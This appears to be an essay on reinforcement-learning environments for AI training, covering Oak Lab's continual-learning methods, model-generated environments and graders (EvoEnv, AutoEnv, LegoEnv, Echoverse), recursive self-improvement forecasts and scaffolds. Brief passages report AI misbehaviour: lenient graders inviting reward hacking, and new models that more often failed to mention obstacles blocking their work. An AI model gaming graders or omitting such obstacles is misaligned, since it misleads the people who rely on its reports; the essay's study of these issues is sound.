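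AlphaZero passes this test because, once people had written the rules of chess, it could have kept producing useful games without further human work. The calendar task fails as soon as the model can solve it every time. But the test measures how the labs work today, and a model that could invent, check and select its own tasks would pass it even if it trained only in simulation.

Huang offered self-driving cars as a counterexample. As she understood it, the newest companies train mainly in simulation, adjust the system for real roads and get good results. Javed didn't dispute the results, but he asked how many engineers it took to build the simulator, find where it differed from the road and correct it. He also asked whether the only problems worth solving are those that justify such a team. A commercial lab may have plenty of problems that do, but Javed is right about the biologist with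 her slides, whose problem is worth solving even if it doesn't justify a team of engineers.

Javed and Sutton accept simulation, but they want the agent to learn its own simulator from experience, so that it can correct the simulator when a prediction fails instead of waiting for a person to notice. Sutton said that the field has no examples of a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it, though he expected someone to find an exception. MuZero is one, at least for games. Javed made the narrower claim that no system does this with abstractions it discovered for itself.

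### What Oak Lab proposes

In 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. They are first trying to solve *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network that changes all its weights to fit one new example damages what it had already learned.

Some companies avoid this by learning from many users. The coding tool Cursor improves its model for suggesting edits with data from more than 400 million requests a day, but every user is teaching it the same skill. Learning one company's habits is harder. Charlie O'Neill of the model-training platform Baseten described the difficulty in a conversation summarised by 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. After several hundred small updates, a model trained by imitating examples or by distillation loses general abilities. RL preserves those abilities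 better because it changes the weights very little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge.

Sutton's first remedy is a separate learning rate, or step size, for each weight. In the simplest form of training, the change to weight i is

Δwᵢ = −αᵢ × gᵢ

where gᵢ measures how the error would change if the weight increased slightly, and αᵢ is the step size. Ordinary training of this kind uses the same α for every weight. Suppose instead that a weight important to old knowledge has a step size of 0.0001 and a spare one has 0.1. The same error signal then moves the old weight a thousand times less. Nobody sets these numbers by hand. In the design that Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines, the network learns each step size from how well its updates work on later experience.

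The other remedy, *continual backpropagation*, is for networks that gradually lose their ability to learn. Training normally starts from random weights, and their variety gives the network many possible features to develop. Sutton says that long training uses up this variety. Continual backpropagation keeps adding units with random weights, and ordinary training then determines which are useful.

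The evidence is much weaker than Sutton's claim that forgetting is "totally curable". He and other colleagues published continual backpropagation in *Nature*, but in the conversation neither he nor Javed reported results for either method in a large language model. Javed thinks a lab would have to train a new model from scratch, rather than add the methods to an existing one, so that the model learned how to learn along with everything else. Sutton hopes to have the two methods working together within a couple of years. The company's longer-term goal is a model with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, which Javed concedes is impossible with today's memory chips.

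### Positions in late 2026

In November 2026 Patel adopted much of the argument he had once found implausible. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that AI was a couple of years, possibly months, from matching the best human AI researchers. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics had changed his mind. Within about three years, models had gone from failing at four-digit addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where models excel, because labs can measure whether a change makes training more efficient and don't much care about the theory.

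He has not changed his view of what models lack. Eleven days later, in Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that models are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editing. But he no longer believes that this weakness puts AGI far off, because he now expects models with narrow skills to do the research that removes the weakness. That position is incompatible with the dilemma, whether or not he would call it a withdrawal, because environments that help to train an AI researcher are not pointless even if models can soon learn on the job.

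One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that AI research is not so easy to score. Somebody has to turn vague aims into measures that a model can't game, and she thinks this is done mostly through data and environments. Patel replied with a study that he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, had run to compare training data and model designs from 2019 onwards. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs, much as Millidge had guessed. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. Patel's reply works well for the early stage of training on general text, but less well for legal or financial environments, where lawyers and bankers write the rubrics.

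In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert accepts that models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, automated research would give labs better versions of their current models but would not solve the biologist's problem.

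Millidge has become more optimistic about RL. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he described a future in which AI masters everything people put into an environment but a gap remains between simulation and reality. He thought this outcome unlikely because RL already generalises in practice.

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote Mechanize's argument that labs should pay more for tasks and was a researcher at Google DeepMind by November 2026, still expects full automation to take a long time. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave a median date of 2040 for it and a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He doubts that AI could speed up its own development many times over with a fixed supply of computation and real-world data. Patel's dilemma does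 not apply to this combination of views. Someone who expects AGI around 2040 can sell environments without contradicting themselves, because the environments would be useful for years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, on the other side of that debate, thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. He expects weaknesses such as the need for so much data to disappear fairly soon afterwards, so an environment bought today would be useful for only a year or two.

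## Whether AI can build the environments and replace the scaffolds

How long a hand-built environment stays useful also depends on how soon a model can write its replacement. Models can already write small environments for a few dollars each. They are worse at writing graders that people can trust, particularly for office work.

### A model that writes its own puzzles

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Build the Environment*, tested the whole process on a small scale. Their system, EvoEnv, uses one language model as both generator and solver. The generator looks at a few example environments and writes a new one as a short Python program. The program must create problems of a chosen difficulty, compute the reference answers, put the problems into words and score replies. The solver then practises on those problems.

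One such puzzle gives the numbers 3, 4, 8, 10 and 13 and asks for some that add up to 21. The program can pick 8 and 13 first and use their sum as the target, so a solution exists. Checking a reply only requires adding up the chosen numbers. Finding a solution may mean searching through all 2^n subsets of n numbers, which is about a trillion subsets for 40 numbers. Other puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a large network, are easy for a program but hard for a language model to work through in text. In both cases the model can write a correct grader for problems it often fails to solve.

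Automatic checks test that each new program runs, produces varied problems, accepts its own reference answers and rejects altered ones. The model then reviews the code three times, and a single objection is enough to reject the environment. The environment is also rejected if the solver tries eight problems and gets all of them right or all of them wrong. A last check removes near-copies of earlier environments.

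The generator earns a reward for difficulty,

Q = exp(−(a − 0.3)² / 2σ²)

where a is the solver's success rate and σ sets how quickly the reward falls away from its peak. It therefore earns most for problems that the solver gets right about 30% of the time. It also earns a bonus for novelty. The model's reviews of its own code don't count towards the reward, which removes the direct incentive to write programs that merely please the reviewer. Training updates the model in both roles, and the process starts again.

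One run started with ten environments and produced 840 more in 100 training steps. A 4-billion-parameter model initially averaged 72.4 on eight tests of mathematics, science and code. This method raised its average to 74.8, while training on a fixed set of hand-made environments lowered it to 69.2. Removing either the novelty part of the generator's reward or the part for validity and difficulty eliminated most of the gain.

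The hand-made environments came from *RLVE* (2025), which built 400 of them and used them to raise a smaller model's average score by 3.37 points. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, they also raised a weaker 4-billion-weight model's score slightly, from 49.2 to 50.3, though EvoEnv raised it to 53.1. The hand-made set harmed only the two models that were already good at reasoning, which fits the earlier point that a model stops learning from a task once it has mastered it. But the environments that the model wrote in EvoEnv are very different from office work. Number theory appeared in 68% of them, and a short program could determine every answer.

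### What a few dollars buys

*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) generated small text worlds for an average of $4.12 each. Coding agents turned a theme into rules, wrote the program and repaired it until it ran. As a final test, a stronger and a weaker model played each world. If the weaker model consistently scored higher, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the scoring was close to random and discarded the world. Of 100 themes, 65 produced a usable world.

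These worlds had about six possible actions and 470 lines of code, so the price isn't comparable with $20,000 for a copied website. Zhang and colleagues also used them to measure agents rather than to train leading models.

Agents can handle much larger programs when they have something to copy. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had agents rewrite existing game environments to run faster. The largest was a Pokémon battle simulator with more than 100,000 lines of code. The new version raised training speed from 681 steps per second to about 15 million. According to a summary of the work, such a translation costs less than $10.

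The agents could check their version against the original game by playing the same moves in both and comparing the results, but they still needed detailed tests. When they translated a physics simulation and compared only whole episodes, they had not succeeded after 42 rounds of repair, whereas with separate tests for each component they finished in five. The rules for one new environment, a card game, came from the web. An agent wrote a slow version and then a fast one, and the tests confirmed that the two agreed, but not that the slow version had the rules right. A simulated office has the same problem, because nobody has a complete set of rules to compare it with.

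### From the command line to the office

A lab can get more out of good environments by having models make them harder. The team that trains Tencent's Hunyuan models did this for work at the command line, where a model types instructions to a computer. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, treat a solution as a series of steps, each of which applies a skill in a situation. They define difficulty as a sum over the steps:

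D = Σ [−log p(situation) − log p(skill | situation)]

p is how common the situation or skill is in general, not how often a particular model gets it right. A skill needed in one situation in a hundred adds twice as much difficulty as a skill needed in one in ten. Agents can make a task harder by adding steps or substituting rarer situations or skills. They then check that a reference solution still passes and that doing nothing fails.

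After 200 steps of RL on these environments, two models improved by 14.4 and 18.0 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical command-line work. These large gains partly address the worry that people must write every harder task. But people still reviewed the results during development, and the team turned each fault they found into an automatic check until they found no more. The team also had to choose good starting points. Only 127 of 47,678 public environments were both sound and hard enough, and one requirement was that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fail at least half of its attempts.

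Office work has no equivalent of a failing software test, so the grader is more likely to be wrong. *LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its agents assembled tasks from open-source business applications, public datasets, goals and rules, such as requiring approval for invoices over $10,000. Automatic tests rejected any grader that marked a task complete before work began or marked the reference solution wrong. A capable model still failed all eight attempts in 28% of the 4,662 environments that passed these tests.

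Another agent looked for the cause. In 52% of these cases the grader was wrong, typically because it checked for something that neither the request nor the business rule mentioned. The reference solution happened to include it, so the automatic tests missed the fault. In another 23% the data or tools were faulty, and the remaining 25% of the tasks were sound but too hard. The agents made 997 repairs, which they traced to 33 underlying causes, and the share of environments with at least one success rose from 71.6% to 88.3%.

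A grader that is too lenient is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because it encourages reward hacking, while a strict grader wastes computation by failing every attempt. Jiang and colleagues diagnosed only the environments in which every attempt failed, so they relied on the earlier tests to catch lenient graders. Those tests removed steps from the reference solution and checked that the grader detected the omissions, which catches missing work but not unforeseen shortcuts.

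The training results were good for weaker models and modest for a stronger one. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B solved the tasks, and an older model learned to imitate the solutions that passed. The older model's score on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks that span several simulated applications, doubled from 16.0% to 32.0%. RL with the same graders raised Qwen3.8-27B's own score only from 37.6% to 40.3%, and most differences between the original and trained versions were not statistically significant. Its training scores kept rising after its AutomationBench score levelled off.

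Material from real businesses also helped. In a smaller experiment, training with real datasets and with goals taken from published workflows gave a score of 30.3%. The score fell to 28.0% with model-written datasets and to 27.3% with model-written goals. This weakly supports Sutton's complaint that synthetic worlds leave things out, because each version was trained only once.

Microsoft's Echoverse comes closest to the copied applications that labs buy. People write a few example scenarios, and agents expand them into a detailed specification and build a working application with its own database. Other agents test the result and repair it. For most tasks, the grader compares the database before and after the attempt, so a false report of a booking doesn't pass. After training on solutions from GPT-5.4, a model with 9 billion weights raised its average score from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared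 with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. Twelve of the fourteen tests used applications that had also supplied training tasks. Repairing one application raised the score of a model trained in it from 16.2% to 38.5%.

Microsoft also used early versions of these worlds to train its Fara models, which operate computers. People still supervise the process, though some faults are easier for agents to find. For example, a person sets the number of guests in a booking form without thinking about it, whereas an agent that can't work the control leaves the default and fails every task that depends on it. A database check can confirm that a transfer went through, but not that a memo was persuasive.

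### What the experts still write

Foody, Mercor's chief executive, thinks this last kind of judgement will keep people in the process. In his Sequoia Capital talk, he argued that a model can't reliably grade work beyond its own ability, any more than students can mark their own homework. If a lab relied on Anthropic's Fable to improve Fable itself, he said, the model might get half of the rubric wrong, which is too much noise for training.

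A rough calculation supports his claim about noise. A task in Mercor's public benchmark has about four criteria. If each criterion independently had a 50% chance of being right, the whole rubric would be right 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% of the time. Even if each had a 90% chance, about a third of the rubrics would contain an error.

Foody sells the work of human experts, so he has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but he concedes several exceptions. Mathematics and some code have clear right answers. In cyber defence, one model can attack a system while another defends it, and the outcome shows which did better. A weaker model can also learn from tasks that a stronger one creates. The experiments fit these exceptions. EvoEnv used mathematical puzzles, Fan and colleagues used command-line tasks, and the largest gains from generated office work came when a weaker model imitated a stronger one.

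His claim that people are needed "almost definitionally" goes too far, however, because a model can often check a solution that it couldn't find. This depends on checking being easier than doing the work, which may not be true of a slide deck or a legal memo. Some of the best support for his view comes from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities and doesn't sell environments. It asked models to design new evaluations, which, like environments, need tasks and a way of scoring them. METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

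Mercor appears to pay the experts who write its tasks far more than it spends on inference, the running of AI models. By Foody's figure, the company spends three times as much on inference as on employee salaries, but the experts are not employees, so the figure does not show that its environments are no longer built by hand. Mercor paid experts about two-thirds of its $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of the year, or roughly $410 million. If the remaining $205 million or so had all gone on inference and salaries in a ratio of three to one, inference would have cost about $154 million. It could have cost more only if Mercor was also spending investors' money on it.

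An environment is therefore "hand-built" if people decide what a good result looks like, even if a model writes the files. At Mercor, models help the experts study failed attempts, but the experts decide what goes in the rubric.

### The 24-hour threshold

In a 2025 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt considered whether models would soon take over building environments and cause a jump in progress. He believed that a substantial part of the progress since late 2024 had come from labs acquiring better environments, so anyone who extrapolated that progress was already assuming that environments would keep improving. If labs moved more effort into environments, they would take it from other projects that were nearly as valuable. He also expected automation to arrive gradually, since models would help people build mediocre environments well before they could build excellent ones alone.

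In a footnote, he guessed that human engineers take a few days to build a new class of high-quality environments. He suggested that models might therefore build most of their own once they could complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time, which he expected in "maybe like 3 years", or around 2028.

In METR's latest estimate, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. A 27-hour horizon means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. This appears to pass Greenblatt's mark, but Greenblatt asked for an 80% success rate.

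The gap between the two standards is large. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. A curve of this kind is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% ones, which implies a k of about 0.86. With h at 27 hours, the model would complete a 24-hour task about 53% of the time, and its 80% horizon would be about 5.4 hours. That may be a little low, since gentic.news reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had already reached three to four hours at 80% in May 2026.

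Going from 5.4 hours to 24 takes about 2.2 doublings. At METR's current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach Greenblatt's threshold in about eight months, in the middle of 2027, roughly a year earlier than he guessed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, but that doesn't show how much came from better environments.

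The threshold may be the wrong measure, since the success rate a lab needs depends on how easily it can detect faulty environments. If faults are easy to detect, a model that succeeds half the time is good enough, because the lab can discard the failures. Zhang and colleagues lost a third of their worlds and still paid only a few dollars for each. If faults are hard to detect, even an 80% success rate leaves one environment in five that would train models badly. METR's 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers, unlike building an environment for legal work. So models may pass the threshold in 2027 while labs still need lawyers to write the rubrics.

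### Whether environment companies will last

Critics predict that environment startups will fade as crowdwork firms did, and *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup* gave founders much the same warning. From about 2020, labs paid large crowds of people to write sample answers and choose the better of two replies. According to Foody, demand then moved to lawyers, doctors and engineers, and Mercor grew on that change. A company that sells today's environments could lose its market just as quickly.

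Companies that copy applications look most exposed to automation. Echoverse builds such copies largely with agents, and *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* describes a system in which models clone real websites and set themselves tasks there. Agents trained in these clones also did better on sites they had not seen. Companies that supply expert judgement have more time, though they will have to keep moving to harder work. Foody expects that customers will next want tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours, and simulated colleagues. People tell him that 60% or 70% of their work involves other people, but he estimates that only about 1% of evaluations test this.

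The crowdwork comparison is therefore better evidence for a forecast about products than for a forecast about human labour. Labs stopped needing one kind of human work and began paying more for another. That could happen again, unless models can eventually judge the new work too.

### Scaffolds

People also write scaffolds by hand, and better models may make those unnecessary as well. Some scaffold features are simple but valuable. Jiang and colleagues tested two models with and without a feature that keeps a model's earlier reasoning available after it uses a tool. Without the feature, Qwen3.8-27B scored 5.3 percentage points lower on AutomationBench, and another model scored 6.5 points lower. The drop for Qwen3.8-27B was about twice its gain from RL in the generated environments. But this feature only preserves the model's own reasoning and contains no human advice about how to do the job,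 so Sutton's criticism hardly applies to it.

More specific improvements seem to generalize poorly. Zhang and colleagues had models study an agent's attempts and then rewrite parts of the agent, such as its prompt or code. A method that added about 8 points across six environments added only about 3 across all 36. Choosing a different method for each environment worked better, but that requires more tailoring. The result fits the bitter lesson, since solutions fitted to a few cases became much less useful as the number of cases grew.

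Training can also move part of the scaffold's job into the model. Fan and colleagues trained their models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. When a long attempt nears the limit of the model's context, the scaffold has the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. They treated summarising as one of the model's actions, so RL rewarded summaries that led to success. People still decided when the model should summarise, but the model learned what to keep. Brown and Hagemann of Prime Intellect had predicted such a shift.

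None of these experiments followed one scaffold through several generations of models, which would directly test whether better models outgrow it. A new model can also require additions to its scaffold. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The company substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. Sutton distrusted this kind of hand-written advice, but a few lines of instructions take little effort to write, and OpenAI can delete them once a later model doesn't need them.
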